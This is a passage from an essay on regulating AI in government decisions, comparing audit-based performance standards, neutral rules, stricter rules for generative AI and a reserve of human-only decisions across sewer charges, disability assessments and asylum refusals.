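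Caputo proposes the most detailed version of this standard. Before relying on an AI system, a US agency would compile a "Model and System Dossier" covering the system's purpose, data, error rates for different groups, stress test results and every later change. The agency would also name the officials responsible there and state whether a person reviews each output. Independent auditors would check the work.

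Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had met the audit standards. A claimant could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed, but a general complaint that AI is untrustworthy would fail. If an update to the AI noticeably changed who received a benefit or which evidence counted, the agency would have to announce and explain it, because it would in effect have changed the rule.

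Caputo's proposal suits decisions that officials make in large numbers with little discretion. When values conflict, Caputo wants AI to clarify the choice without making it.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), two law scholars, object that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. They add that automated decisions tend to rely on what someone can count, which changes the decision itself. Language models weaken this second objection, because they can read a letter about a funeral without anyone turning it into numbers. But the first objection remains, and Solove and Matsumi would still doubt that a model that describes hardship well could judge what a person in hardship deserves.

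Accuracy can also be hard to define. An auditor can recalculate a fee, but two careful officials may disagree about hardship. Comparing a model's decisions with past ones measures how well it imitates officials, including their mistakes. In the year of the Home Office pilot, reviewers rated only about half of the sampled asylum decisions satisfactory.

Even a good accuracy figure can hide a choice about who bears the errors. In this invented example, officials and a model each decide the same 10,000 claims.

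| | Officials | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 500 |
| Wrong grants | 400 | 100 |
| Total errors | 600 | 600 |

The two are equally accurate, but the model wrongly refuses 300 more people. A city that wanted to save money might prefer the model, but claimants would not. Caputo would make agencies disclose which errors they are willing to tolerate and how they decided. Voters and courts could then see the choice, though they would still have to judge whether it was right.

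A performance standard also has to specify what reasons a claimant would get. Coglianese and David Lehr propose in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), as quoted by Galetta and Hofmann, that agencies disclose what an algorithm optimises, how it does so and which input variables it uses. This would be useful for a scoring system such as Austria's AMAS, because a job seeker would learn what it predicted and from which data. It would be nearly useless for a language model, because Novak would learn only that the developer had trained the model to write probable text and preferred answers, and that the input was her whole file. She would also need the case-by-case record that Galetta and Hofmann propose.

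Auditing may also cost too much. Caputo concedes that the proposal fails if audit costs rise as fast as the complexity of the systems, because it would then only add paperwork.

### A sewer charge, a disability assessment and an asylum refusal

The four positions lead to the same answer in some cases and very different ones in others.

| | Sewer charge | Disability assessment | Asylum refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
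| Same rules for all software | Software may decide, with legal authority and a right to review | Same duties for a points system and a language model | Same duties, with more demanding safeguards |
| Stricter rules for generative AI | No extra rules for a fixed formula | Extra records and checks if a model reads the medical evidence | Extra records and checks even for summaries |
| Decisions reserved to people | Outside a narrow reserve | Unclear | Very likely inside the reserve |
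| Performance standard | Easy to test | Software may decide if trials support it | Very hard to test |

All four allow software to issue the sewer charge. The city has no reason to let a language model do the arithmetic, though a model could help write the covering letter. The charge still needs care, because Robodebt was a simple calculation too. It would have passed an audit that checked only whether the software followed its formula, so auditors also have to check the formula against the law.

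The four positions differ most clearly on disability benefits, and Australia is already debating similar decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool that has set funding levels for older people's care since November 2025, using information that human assessors collect. Some people asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened, and the tool gave them a lower level of support. The assessors could not override it. By mid-2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Senate had passed a bill requiring such tools to support professional judgement, not replace it, but the lower house had not yet voted.

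Under neutral rules, the lack of an override is equally serious whether the tool adds up points or uses a language model. Stricter rules for generative AI would apply only if the tool were generative. Supporters of a humanity reserve would have to decide whether working out how much help a person needs is a measurement or a moral judgement. It involves both, so they might let software score how far someone can walk and have a human assessor decide the level of support.

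A supporter of the performance standard would first ask how often the tool was wrong. It is impossible to tell from the 834 requests without knowing the total number of assessments and the share that reviewers changed. An independent panel could assess a random sample of the same people and compare its results with the tool's and the assessors'. If overrides added more errors than they removed, Huq's argument would favour improving the tool over restoring the override. Supporters of the Senate bill would probably still want a professional to be able to help the person she is assessing.

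A bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme takes the opposite approach. According to iTnews, it would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a state of mind. This would avoid the problem in *Pintarich*, where a mental process was missing, by treating the computer's output as that process. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported in August that the bill had passed a vote.

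Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill lacked adequate safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review. He also co-directs the Human Technology Institute, so it is possible to prefer neutral rules and still want strict ones.

All four positions currently support having a human decide whether to refuse asylum, or at least make full automation hard to justify. Neutral rules require the state to consider the applicant's evidence properly, and existing software has not been shown to do that alone. Supporters of stricter rules would worry about invented or missing facts in the reasons. A mistaken refusal can lead to the applicant's death, which makes asylum one of the strongest candidates for a humanity reserve. A performance test would lack reliable answers to check decisions against, because the state rarely learns what would have happened to the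 people it refused. For the same reason, Huq probably would not give asylum decisions to machines.

The positions also differ on AI summaries of asylum interviews. Someone who wants stricter rules for generative AI would require each sentence of the summary to link to the transcript, and would let the applicant correct the summary. A supporter of the performance standard would accept a summary without these safeguards if caseworkers made better decisions with it in a trial. A humanity reserve allows the summary as long as the caseworker really decides, which is hard to establish if she has not read the transcript.

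### Disagreements about facts and about what the state owes people

Some of these disputes are about facts that can be tested. A city could give 1,000 closed housing files to officials and to a model, then ask a panel to judge both sets of decisions without knowing who made them. It could also test whether officials using the model decide better than officials or the model alone, and whether the model treats some groups worse. Researchers can study whether audits become cheaper with practice and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The results will change as models improve and may differ between tasks, so evidence that a model applies savings limits well would not show that it judges hardship well.

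Nešpor and colleagues cite a survey in which certain age groups considered automated decisions fairer than human ones. But a survey cannot establish whether the state should follow the majority's preference when a particular claimant wants to speak to a person.

Other disputes are about what the state owes people, and no trial can settle them. One is how many wrong grants are as bad as one wrong refusal. Another is whether Novak is entitled only to a correct result, or also to the real reasons for it and to an official who is accountable for it.

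These positions would differ even over a model that made fewer errors than officials for every group of claimants, including fewer wrong refusals. Supporters of the performance standard would let it decide. Supporters of neutral rules would still require legal authority, notice and review, as they would for a calculator. Among people who want stricter rules for generative AI, those who worry mainly about errors could drop their objection, while those who care about genuine reasons would wait until someone could read them from the model. A supporter of a humanity reserve would still want a person to decide whether to refuse asylum, even if that meant some additional errors.
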